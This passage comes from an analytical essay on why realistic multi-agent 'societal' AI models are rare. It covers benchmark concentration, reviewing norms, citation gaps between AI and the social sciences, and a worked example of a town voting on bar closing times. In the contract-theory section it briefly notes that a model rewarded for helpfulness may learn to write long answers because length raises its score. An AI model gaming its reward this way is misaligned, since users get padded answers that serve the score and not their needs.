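where *x̄* is the average number of uses per dataset. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means that papers use all the datasets equally often, and 1 means that they all use the same one. If a task had four datasets with 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses, *G* would be 0.45 and the corrected score 0.60. The median task reached 0.60 in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though less in the processing of natural language.

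They also examined how often researchers borrow a dataset that somebody created for another task. The table gives the median across tasks.

| Field | Papers using borrowed datasets | Datasets created for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Natural language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Outside language processing, the typical task had more datasets created for it than borrowed from other tasks, but its papers used the borrowed ones more. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers used datasets developed for that task. If research on societal models follows this pattern, building a suitable testbed will not be enough to get researchers to use it.

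Data can also lose its context when researchers borrow it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a set of diabetes records from the Akimel O'odham, a Native American people whom outside researchers had studied intensively. Machine-learning researchers have used the records thousands of times as a "toy" problem for comparing methods, but a better score on them does not show that anybody's health has improved. Similarly, a model that starts from real survey answers could still measure nothing that matters to the people who gave them.

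Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses in a separate analysis. Koch and colleagues give some good reasons for this concentration. Researchers have to study a benchmark closely before they can trust it, and large datasets are expensive or depend on privileged access, as with medical records. They also argue that researchers gain credibility from competing on a well-known dataset, but their figures cannot separate the effect of this motive from that of the other reasons.

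Most new benchmarks attract little attention. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language processing from the same site. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. Among datasets whose first results appeared in 2018, the most popular fifth or so had as many papers as the rest combined.

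Ott and colleagues grouped 1,079 curves of best benchmark scores over time by shape, using only benchmarks with enough results. Of these curves, 460 grew steadily, 241 stayed flat before a sudden jump, and 378 came close to their highest value early and then hardly moved. A curve can be flat because methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest or the benchmark has no room left for better scores, and the shape alone does not show which of these is the cause.

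Koch and Ott relied on the same site, so their results are not independent, and both datasets end by 2022. Newer work has similar results. *DataFinder* (2023), a system that recommends datasets, used automatic tags to identify which datasets papers used. In every field, more than half of the papers with a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular, and nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, also finds that a few datasets dominate its field, while many others are rarely used.

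Roughly half of the benchmarks in two of AI's busiest fields have results from fewer than three dates, so neglect of a realistic testbed for societal models is weak evidence that researchers are averse to realism.

### How to count societal models

Gorsane and colleagues counted environments in team learning, Tewolde and colleagues looked at leaderboards, and the studies of datasets covered tasks that mostly involve a single model. These surveys show that research is concentrated, but none was designed to count societal models, so they don't show how rare realistic ones are.

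Researchers counting societal models could follow the procedure of Gorsane and colleagues, who fixed their search terms and a closing date, set rules for inclusion, standardised the names of environments and published their records. Researchers would also have to search journals in economics, political science and sociology. They could test the search by checking whether it finds relevant models they already know.

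They would then draw a random sample and have two people independently check each model for five features: real preference data, AI systems with different principals, a working institution, a measure of how well people's preferences are served, and validation.

Recording each of the five features separately would be more informative than a single label such as "realistic", because it would show which feature is usually missing. If models with real preference data still lacked validation, a shortage of preference data could not fully explain why realistic models are scarce. If social-science journals published models with all five features but AI papers never cited them, distance between disciplines would seem a more important cause.

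The sample would have to be large. If researchers read 300 randomly chosen papers and found no model with all five features, the true share could still be as high as 1%, because at that share a sample of 300 would include no such model about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One percent of the 4,200 search results for "LLM social simulation" in early 2026 would be 42 papers.

Even a perfect count of published papers would leave out models that reviewers rejected and projects that researchers abandoned or never started. Gorsane and colleagues' wider collection included some rejected papers, so researchers could fill part of this gap. If many realistic models were submitted and rejected, that would suggest that reviewing contributes to their scarcity. A lack of submissions would fit any of the four explanations, including researchers' expectation that reviewers would reject such models.

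## Interviews, surveys and review records: what gets accepted and rewarded

More direct evidence about what reviewers ask for and reward comes from interviews, an audit of the claims researchers make about their results, and histories of how machine learning researchers came to judge work in their field. Most of this evidence comes from outside multi-agent research, in fields such as language processing and computer vision, so it applies to societal models only by analogy.

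### What reviewers ask for

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, which rank AI models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Three worked on language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in a field withheld for anonymity. All three language-processing researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with state-of-the-art models or methods. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy had not encountered this demand. One of those in human-computer interaction explained that papers in the field may use models that are no longer the newest. The two in systems and privacy work in fields that judge research by theoretical guarantees such as formal proofs.

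One participant said that reviewers sometimes asked why a study had not used a larger model, although a university budget could not pay for one. Another, who worked in language processing, looked for problems that the leaderboards did not cover instead of competing on crowded benchmarks. A dominant benchmark can therefore lead some researchers to work on neglected problems.

The sample was small and junior, with five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and personal contacts. One researcher conducted and analysed all the interviews. The participants described reviews from memory, and five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Even the agreement of all three language-processing researchers is weak evidence about their field. If only half of the field's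 researchers had encountered the demand, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three members of a random sample had encountered it.

Still, the contrast between human-computer interaction and language processing is suggestive, because researchers in both fields use the same language models but publish under different norms. If demands for comparison were the main obstacle to societal models, validated societal models should be more common in human-computer interaction. The counts in the previous section can't test this because they don't separate the two fields.

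Researchers who start from a practical problem, such as mapping land use from satellite images, report similar trouble. Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, list four objections that they consider familiar to anyone who has submitted such work to a machine-learning conference. The last column of the table illustrates each objection with a model of the town choosing when its bars close.

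| Objection | Reply by Rolnick and colleagues | The same objection to a model of the town |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | Standard datasets often differ in structure from the practical problem | It has no StarCraft results to compare |
| Limited applicability | Some reviewers dismiss whole fields, such as agriculture or healthcare, as niche | It covers only one town |
| Too simple | Simplicity can be a goal, because people have to be able to use the method | The institution is an ordinary vote |
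| Not innovative | Understanding a problem and combining known methods to solve it is a contribution | Economists already know that people exaggerate their preferences |

Rolnick and colleagues write from experience and do not count how often reviewers raise these objections. They blame how reviewers interpret the conferences' guidelines more than the guidelines themselves. They also accept that some application papers are too narrow for a machine-learning conference and belong in a journal for the field of application. A reviewer who complains that a model covers only one town may be right, since the findings may not hold in other towns.

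*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) makes a different complaint about reviewing. It argues that reviewers mistake scale and complexity for depth, and so favour large models, elaborate training and intricate theory. This too is an opinion, with no counts to support it. The paper proposes valuing small experiments that isolate one mechanism. If the diagnosis is correct, stylised games should also struggle in review, and the remedy would help them at least as much as it would help realistic models.

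The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is popular despite its heavy computing demands, which also suggests that reviewers do not favour games simply because they are small. The interviews and complaints both show a preference for familiar comparisons, which are possible with a small game but not with a new societal model.

None of these works examines a collection of reviews. Where conferences publish the reviews of rejected papers, researchers could compare multi-agent submissions that use familiar environments with those that use new ones, and count how often reviewers ask for standard baselines. Organisers could get stronger evidence from an experiment that gives some reviewers a version of a paper tested in a familiar environment and others a version tested in an unfamiliar one.

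### Claims to the state of the art

Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six large conferences for "state of the art" and its variants.

| Conference | Abstracts with the phrase, 2021 | Abstracts with the phrase, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 53% | 41% |
| AAAI (artificial intelligence) | 37% | 36% |
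| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 25% | 28% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 29% | 24% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 22% | 23% |
| ACL (language processing) | 33% | 20% |

Across the conferences, 5,974 of the 20,610 papers accepted in 2025, or 29%, have abstracts containing the phrase "state of the art". This count includes abstracts that only describe other people's models that way, and misses those that make the same claim in different words, such as "the best performance". Finding out whether such claims help a paper get accepted would require the same figure for rejected papers, which the search did not cover.

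Oh then checked how much a higher rank on a leaderboard means. The audit took ten public leaderboards, for tasks that included answering questions, recognising speech and forecasting, and compared every pair of leading models. Eight of the leaderboards had 20 models in the comparison and two had 14, which makes 1,702 pairs. In each pair, the model with the better average score counted as the winner. If δ is the winner's advantage on a single task, the winner failed the audit if any of these was true:

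- The average of δ was no more than 0.2 times its standard deviation, so the advantage was small compared with its variation from task to task.
- The winner did better on no more than 60% of the tasks.
- Removing 20% of the tasks or fewer could reverse the ranking.

The share of pairs that failed ranged from 39% on a general-knowledge leaderboard to 75% on a forecasting one. It was below half on four of the ten leaderboards and about 52% across all pairs. On the general-knowledge leaderboard, failures were most frequent among the top ten models, where researchers are most likely to claim the state of the art. The failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

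The audit covered pairs of models on leaderboards, not the claims in papers. A failure can also result either from weak evidence or from tasks that differ so much that no model is best at most of them. Oh does not try to separate these two causes.

The second cause would be normal in a societal model. In the bar example, multiplying the second group's scale by 1.2 gave late closing a higher total than early closing, 240 to 228. If each resident counts as a task, late closing fails all three tests. It is worse for 60 of the 100 residents, its average advantage is only 0.03 standard deviations, and removing three of its supporters would reverse the result. The example contains no measurement error, so the ranking is fragile because the residents disagree. A reviewer who treated that fragility as a flaw would penalise the model for including the disagreement it is meant to study.

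Oh recommends that authors report how often and by how much a method wins, and choose their words accordingly. For a model of the town, this would mean reporting who gains and who loses along with the total. Oh does not want conferences to require papers to pass these tests.

### How scores became decisive

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the demand for better scores to a change in American research funding. They interviewed 45 people, searched archives and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

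From the 1960s, the military research agency DARPA gave a few universities large grants with few conditions. Their researchers disagreed about what intelligence was. Because computers were weak, the researchers tested their theories on toy problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and simulated worlds made of blocks. Methods that worked on these problems rarely worked on harder ones, though the researchers had assumed they would. Funding collapsed in the late 1980s after the field failed to deliver what its leaders had promised.

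In 1987 DARPA organised a speech recognition contest in which programs transcribed recordings they had not encountered before, and it scored them on the share of words they got right. A statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively. Other fields copied the format, and according to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art result eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning conferences.

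Toy problems flourished when researchers had the most freedom, and the early benchmarks moved part of the field from puzzles to recorded speech and scanned handwriting. This history does not support the idea that benchmarks keep researchers on toy problems.

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks narrowed the field in another way. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest in image recognition with over 10% less error than any competitor. Publications on neural networks then grew very quickly, while publications on other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the field shrank. Koch and Peterson's explanation is that when a paper's value depends on beating the best score, the safest career choice is to make a small change to the method that holds the record. Scores also displaced other measures of quality. Papers used to include graphs of how accuracy improved with the amount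 of training data, which rewarded methods that could learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs.

A simpler reading of the same figures is that researchers adopted neural networks because they worked better once there was enough data and computing power. Koch and Peterson give data and computing power a large role in their account. They also describe about 25 years in which benchmarks coexisted with several competing families of methods, partly because peer review and theory still rewarded qualities other than accuracy. So benchmarks alone do not seem to narrow a field.

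The narrowing they measured is also in methods, whereas the scarcity of societal models concerns which problems researchers choose. Their argument suggests a cause for this scarcity but doesn't test it. Scoring accuracy requires a correct answer, and the town's choice has none until somebody picks a welfare function.

Having social data does not remove this difficulty. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which researchers predicted how young people's lives would turn out. Every entry predicted poorly, which led researchers to ask whether such outcomes can be predicted at all. The contest was realistic, and it had a clear score because each prediction could be checked against what happened. Whether an institution serves people well cannot be checked in the same way. The paper also points out that a benchmark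 score alone supports conclusions only about new cases from the same source as the test data. A model of the town would need further evidence before anyone used it to predict what happens under a different voting rule.

Many of these complaints also appear in the wider literature. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks. They report that careful evaluation competes with publishing new models for researchers' time, that work on datasets has low status, and that the authority of established benchmarks makes it hard for new ones to gain users. One study they cite compared medical benchmarks with clinicians' needs and found none for the tasks clinicians most urgently wanted. They also note that AI audits often ignore the risks of several systems interacting.

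Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critiques, followed the citations, and kept only works mainly about problems with benchmarks. Their review is therefore a good guide to which complaints recur, but it cannot show how the harms of benchmarks compare with their benefits. Part of its argument about narrowing comes from Koch and Peterson, so the two works are not independent evidence for it.

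### The case for benchmarks

Research judged without benchmarks did not always get careful expert review. In the decades of unconditional grants, some DARPA managers lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work they funded. According to a history quoted by Koch and Peterson, they judged a project partly by the "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" they saw when researchers presented it. The researchers had an unspoken agreement not to embarrass each other in front of the managers. One researcher recalled that the students of a few famous professors were "in" and everyone else was out.

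A score on unseen data made it harder to win support with confident promises. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Max Welling credits benchmarking with "keeping us honest". Benchmarking also gave unfashionable ideas a chance. BBN's program won despite the linguists' contempt, and Andrew Gordon Wilson says in the same collection that neural networks carried a stigma until ImageNet changed people's minds. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says that benchmarks worked better than statisticians had reason to expect. Statisticians would have kept the test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers published theirs and competed on them for years.

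Benchmarks also save reviewers time. By Oh's counts, the six conferences accepted 8,576 papers in 2021 and 20,610 in 2025, and reviewers had to read the rejected submissions as well. A reviewer can compare a row of scores in minutes. To judge a model of the town, a reviewer has to examine the survey of residents, the voting rule, the welfare function and the validation, and few machine-learning reviewers have training in all of these. If conferences stopped asking for benchmark results and put nothing in their place, reviewers might rely on reputation and taste instead.

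These advantages have weakened in some respects. The audit shows that an average score can itself encourage a claim that the results do not support. Entry has also become expensive, as it was for the participant who could not afford a larger model. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. This favours small games in multi-agent research, because almost anyone can afford to run them. A realistic simulation with thousands of LLM agents could be too expensive for the kind of newcomers who once entered the field through benchmarks.

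### What the conferences accept now

Leading conferences do publish work that doesn't beat previous scores. NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since at least 2021. According to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch, Denton and colleagues' study of dataset use won a best paper award in that track, although it proposed no new method. In 2025 the track included TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets whose maintainers update it when they find flaws or new models appear. ICML accepted CoopEval, and in 2026 it published the position papers by Oh and Diaz-Rodriguez, which both criticise the field's publication norms.

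Written standards have changed too, mainly to make results easier to repeat. Machine learning now has a reproducibility checklist, which grew out of a NeurIPS programme in 2019. Oh argues that such standards still do not cover whether a comparison justifies the claim based on it, and recommends adding this question to submission checklists and reviewer guidelines. The precedent is medicine, where a shared checklist for clinical trials changed how researchers report them without requiring new experiments. An author who adopts modest language may lose out to rivals who don't, so Oh thinks the conferences have to act.

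Rolnick and colleagues want some of the reviewers of each application paper to have experience in the relevant field. They warn that matching reviewers to papers by keyword works badly, because a word like "forests" may refer to trees or to a statistical method. Under their proposal, the reviewers for a model of the town would include someone who knows about voting or survey research.

A special track mainly rewards the people who build a testbed. Someone who later uses it to test a new method still has to persuade reviewers who may never have seen it, and has few earlier results to offer for comparison. A conference can therefore publish many realistic testbeds that hardly anyone uses.

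### Why nobody switches first

A small coordination game with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. Suppose 100 researchers each choose between an old game and a realistic testbed. A user of the old game gets 2 points, plus 0.1 for every researcher who uses it. A user of the testbed gets 6 points, plus 0.1 for every researcher who uses it, but loses 3 points for setting it up.

If everyone uses the old game, each researcher gets 2 + 10 = 12. The first to switch gets 6 + 0.1 − 3 = 3.1. If everyone switches, each gets 6 + 10 − 3 = 13. Both situations are Nash equilibria, so the researchers can stay with the old game indefinitely even though they would all be better off if everyone switched. The game resembles a Stag Hunt because a researcher does better by switching if the others have switched, but worse by switching alone.

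When *n* researchers have switched, the next one compares

- staying: 2 + 0.1(100 − *n*)
- switching: 6 + 0.1(*n* + 1) − 3

Switching pays once *n* reaches 45. If someone else bears the set-up cost, it pays once *n* reaches 30.

| Researchers on the testbed | Each user of the old game gets | Each testbed user gets | Each testbed user gets if someone else pays the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | – | – |
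| 30 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 45 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 90 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 100 | – | 13 | 16 |

Researchers are still worse off just after the threshold is reached. With 45 on the testbed, everybody has 7.5 points, well below the original 12. Those who cover their own costs get back to 12 only once 90 have switched, or 60 if someone else covers the costs. A group of 45 who agreed to move together would therefore risk staying worse off if too few of the other 55 followed.

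Paying the set-up cost does not start the process either, because a lone researcher would still get only 6.1 instead of 12. A set-up grant would have to reach a large group at once or come with some assurance that about 30 researchers will take part.

Reviewers could also change the payoffs by no longer demanding familiar comparisons. Those demands account for part of the 0.1 points per fellow user, and the rest comes from scientific benefits such as shared code and results that others can check. If dropping the demands lowered the value of each fellow user to 0.04, everyone on the old game would get 6 points. A researcher would get 6.04 by switching alone if someone else had paid the set-up cost. This may be closer to the situation in fields where the interviewed researchers had met no demand for state-of-the-art comparisons.

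All of this assumes that the testbed is worth 6 points to its users and the old game only 2, which defenders of simple games dispute. If the testbed were also worth 2, a complete switch would leave everyone with a net 9 points, and staying with the old game would be better. In both cases, an observer would see 100 researchers using the old game. Lasting use of the testbed after a subsidy would not show which value is right, because once everybody is on it, going back alone yields only 2.1. Better evidence would be findings from the testbed that hold in real settings where findings from the old game fail.

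## Citation studies: what machine learning takes from economics and sociology

If distance between disciplines explains why realistic models are scarce, AI papers should rarely cite the social sciences or have authors trained in them. Researchers have measured both. Citations are only a rough guide to influence, since a paper may mention another field in passing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) describes such passing mentions in many papers on AI safety and AI ethics, two fields with overlapping concerns.

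### What AI papers cite

The most detailed figures are for language processing. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) traced about 3.1 million citations from 76,745 papers published between 1965 and 2022, and used a classifier to sort the cited papers into 23 fields. The last column of the table gives each field's share of the 209 million papers in the database. These shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some papers belong to several fields.

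| Field | Share of citations from language processing | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 81.8% | 7% |
| Linguistics | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.8% | 3% |
| Psychology | 2.6% | 5% |
| Sociology | 1.0% | 2% |
| Eighteen other fields, including economics | 4.2% | 84% |

Language researchers cite sociology about half as often as its size alone would suggest. Economics shares the remaining 4.2% with seventeen other fields, including medicine, law and political science. The classifier is correct about 86% of the time, so its errors could account for much of a share as small as 1%.

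Computer science received about 54% of language researchers' citations to other fields in 1990 and 83% in 2020. The share of their citations going to their own field also rose, from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020, but this only brought them level with the average for all 23 fields. They differ from other fields in how heavily their outside citations favor computer science.

Wahle and colleagues also calculate an index of diversity,

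*D* = 1 − Σ *p*²

where *p* is the share of citations that goes to each field. It is 0 if all citations go to one field and approaches 1 if they spread evenly over many. They report 0.57 for language processing, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 81.8% of citations go to one field, *D* cannot exceed 0.33. The plain percentages are a safer guide.

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines AI as a whole from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Co-author Iyad Rahwan adds in a summary, *evolution of AI*, that AI researchers have come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. Social scientists, in turn, are less likely to cite AI research by authors in industry, according to Frank in *The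 evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, which also reports that companies have overtaken universities as the field's central hubs.

Industry funding does not seem to be the main reason for the narrow range of citations. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences up to 2022. Eight of the ten most-cited fields belonged to computer science, regardless of who funded the research. The top ten fields received 77% of the citations from industry-funded papers, 75% from papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% from papers without external funding.

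AI researchers also favour their own community when citing work within computer science. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that papers on language, machine learning and computer vision from 2022 to 2024 cited their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have at random. Ordinary specialisation may therefore explain part of the distance from sociology.

A low citation rate is not always a fault, since a paper on machine translation may not need sociology. Wahle and colleagues found that machine translation papers gave 65.7% of their citations to other machine translation papers, while ethics papers gave only 6.1% to other ethics papers. A better test of the explanation would count citations to economics and sociology only in papers about serving people with conflicting preferences.

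### Who writes the papers

In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) looked at authors instead of citations. They collected 101,919 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024 and inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications. They also trained a classifier to recognise sentences about ethical values or social problems in the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

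| | Computer scientists and engineers only | With social scientists or humanists, but no natural scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of sentences about society | 7.8% | 20.9% |
| Papers whose main question is about society | 8% | 35% |
| Share of all sentences about society, 2014 | 49.0% | 25.7% |
| Share of all sentences about society, 2024 | 71.2% | 3.8% |

Teams that included natural scientists or medical researchers, some of which also included social scientists, wrote about a quarter of the sentences in both years. Almost all of the change between the two years was a shift in authorship from social scientists and humanists to teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers.

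The classifier identifies a paper's topic but doesn't measure how well the paper treats it. Social scientists may also join projects that were already about society, so adding one to another team might not change its questions. Some of the decline could come from how authors are classified, because Markus and colleagues note that computational social scientists may count as computer scientists. The collection also leaves out much of what social scientists publish in their own journals. Even so, the figures fit the disciplinary distance explanation, since more AI papers now discuss society without a social scientist among the authors.

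Distance can also develop between groups who work on similar problems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of papers supplied over 85% of the connections between the two. The camps were less separate by another measure, as about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

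AI safety research is seldom about more than one system. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to label 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety research, 19 (0.9%) were mainly about multi-agent safety. They used a narrow definition of safety centred on highly capable systems and gave each paper only one main topic, so some relevant work will be in other categories. Still, with so few papers on multi-agent safety, AI safety researchers have had little occasion to consult economists or sociologists about it.

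### One word, three meanings

Citing more social science would not be enough to make models of alignment realistic if researchers misread what they cite. For example, "preference" means different things in machine learning, economics and sociology, and each meaning requires a different model of society.

| Field | What a preference usually is | What a societal model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A reward function that gives each outcome a number | A separate reward function for each person or group |
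| Economics | A ranking inferred from choices | Real alternatives, budgets, and incentives to reveal or hide the ranking |
| Sociology | Something that groups and institutions help to form | Preferences that can change during the run |

In machine learning, a common way to obtain the numbers is to show people two responses from a language model and ask which is better. As Stanczak, Meade and colleagues explain in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), the usual formula for the chance that a person picks A over B is

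*P*(A over B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

where *r* is the reward. Training adjusts *r* until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible.

Suppose a developer asks all 100 residents of the town with the disputed bars which closing time they prefer, and 60 choose early closing while 40 choose late. If the developer fits one reward function to all the answers, early closing gets a reward ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher than late closing. The result would be the same if all 100 residents were nearly indifferent and each chose early closing 60% of the time. The fitted function therefore doesn't show that the residents disagree, or that the 40 care more.

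Fitting a function to each resident would keep the disagreement, but it would show how strongly people feel only if everyone made careless choices at the same rate. A gap of 4 points predicts that someone makes the same choice 98% of the time, and a gap of 4.8 points predicts 99%. A resident who answers very consistently may therefore seem to feel more strongly when they are only paying more attention.

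Economists traditionally infer how people rank options from what they choose over the alternatives. They can also ask what someone would give up to get an option. Suppose the bars now close late, and each point in the example is worth £10. Each of the sixty would then pay up to £30 for early closing (£1,800 in total), while each of the forty would need at least £40 to accept it (£1,600 in total). If each of the sixty pays £28, each of the forty can receive £42, and everybody is £2 better off.

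Payments have turned a choice with winners and losers into one that benefits everyone. Multiplying the second group's scale by 1.2 raises their minimum to £1,920, making such a deal impossible. Payments also give residents a reason to misstate their values, because the sixty would like to pay less and the forty would like to receive more. And £40 matters more to a poor resident than to a rich one, so comparing people in money doesn't settle how much each person's loss should count.

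A sociologist would want to explain the residents' values. People learn what to want from family, work and neighbours, and the rules they live under can change what they want. Suppose the town closes its bars early and, after some years, twenty of the forty come to share the majority's values. The total for early closing rises from 220 to 260, although the closing time is the same. A model with fixed preferences would miss this change. If preferences can change, the modeller would have to specify whether to judge the rule by what residents wanted before it or by what they want now, because otherwise an institution could score well by training people to like it.

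A societal model could use all three meanings, with rewards to direct the AI systems, observed choices to estimate what people want, and social influence to change what they want. Each needs its own data. Answers to one survey might be enough for the reward functions, but measuring how a rule changes what people want would require repeated observations of the same people.

### Different timetables and standards of proof

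The fields also work at different speeds. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines and decisions within months. Economists and sociologists rely more on journals, where revisions can take years, and sociologists also write books. Gnewuch and Ruas found that AI papers from 2018 to 2022 cited work that was about five years old on average, and most often cited work from two years earlier. If a team tests its model of the town by following residents for five years, its first survey will be as old as the average work an AI paper cites by the time the results appear.

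Standards of evidence differ even among people who study AI. Silva and Oduro's labels show what kinds of evidence papers on safety and ethics use:

| Evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Automated metrics are easy to run and repeat, but they cannot show whether a rule served the people who lived under it. Independent checks also seem rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an audit in which none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite one could still be as high as a quarter.

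Researchers who study the AI literature follow different standards too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines 94 influential papers, read by hand, for their assumptions about value, and defends the sample size as acceptable for close reading in the social sciences. Silva and Oduro used language models to label tens of thousands of abstracts. One of the researchers then checked 131 labels on which two models disagreed, and sided with the study's label 73% of the time. Close reading can uncover an assumption that an abstract never states, but 94 papers chosen for their influence cannot show how common that assumption is in other papers.

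A team modelling the town would face all of these expectations. An economist might ask whether the closing time caused the change in residents' lives, and want a comparison with similar towns that kept their old closing time. A sociologist might ask who refused to be interviewed and what residents understood by "late". Machine-learning reviewers might ask for a familiar baseline. Meeting one demand does little to meet the others, so a mixed team may need more time and money per paper than a team from one field.

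### Attempts to join the fields

Dafoe and colleagues explained in 2020 what they hoped to learn from each discipline. Economists study when people reach arrangements that make them better off, political scientists study how groups make decisions, and sociologists study how social order arises and lasts. In one of their examples, designers of self-driving cars would have to work out how a car can credibly promise to keep moving if another lets it in, and what charge for using busy roads would be best for people's welfare.

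Impressed by deep learning, they asked for training environments in which cooperation can be learned and measured. They defined the field as helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. This definition suits traffic better than the town, where neither closing time benefits everyone unless the residents pay each other. An invitation on these terms may appeal more to social scientists who study gains from cooperation than to those who study lasting conflict.

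Stanczak and colleagues borrow contract theory from economics. They treat the developer or user as a principal and the language model as an agent acting for them, and define a contract as an action paired with a reward. A complete contract would specify the right reward in every situation. Nobody can write one, so the reward has gaps that the model can exploit. For example, a model rewarded for helpful answers may learn to write long ones, because length raises its score even when it does not help the user.

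Contracts between people are incomplete too, and social norms, markets and courts help to fill the gaps. Stanczak and colleagues propose similar support for language models. A model that better accounted for local norms would not recommend an evening at a bar in a place where alcohol is forbidden. Welfare functions could balance the interests of different groups, and outside oversight could supplement the developer's rules. Stanczak and colleagues also want the people affected to help decide what the model should do, because no set of objectives fixed in advance will be enough.

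The analogy is limited because an employee has interests before signing a contract, and pay gives them a reason to act for someone else, whereas the reward in training changes the model itself. A theory about persuading an agent that already has goals may therefore explain little about how to form those goals. The basic framework also leaves out conflicts between principals, since it has only one principal and one agent. Stanczak and colleagues deliberately give no technical details, so their proposal is a research programme and not yet a testable model.

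Leibo, who had led the work on *Gathering* and *Wolfpack*, also co-wrote *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). He and his colleagues reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree. They criticise, for example, coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI system follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They instead treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people manage to live together anyway. They argue that conventions, norms and institutions such as courts and parliaments keep conflicts from becoming destructive.

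They compare convergence to an axiom in geometry, which a theorist can adopt or drop, and do not claim to have disproved it. They argue that dropping it is more useful because many disagreements survive education and debate, though they accept that better information can resolve some. A resident who opposes late closing because of crime might change their mind after seeing police records, while a resident who values quiet might not. A model of the town would therefore have to separate what people believe from what they want.

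Their examples also make it harder to choose a welfare function. Some people think fairness means equal shares, while others would give more to those with greater needs, reward effort or respect an established hierarchy. If residents disagree about fairness, they disagree about how to score the outcome as well as about closing times. A modeller could report the results under several rules or let the simulated residents vote on the rule, but would then have to choose a voting procedure.

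A society can be stable without serving people's preferences. Leibo and colleagues point out that people may obey a rule because they consider it legitimate, because they fear punishment or because it has always been there. A simulation that measured only peace could give a perfect score to a town where some residents had stopped complaining because complaints were useless. Avoiding violence may still be the right aim when no agreement is possible, but a societal model would also have to record who is made worse off to keep the peace.

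### Would closer ties bring realism?

Economists also rely on stylised models, so working with them might produce more small games. AI researchers already take a good deal from economics, but mostly its simplest models. Schelling's checkerboard and the public goods game are part of economics, CoopEval's contracts use existing ideas from game theory, and Stanczak and colleagues' framework has one principal and one agent.

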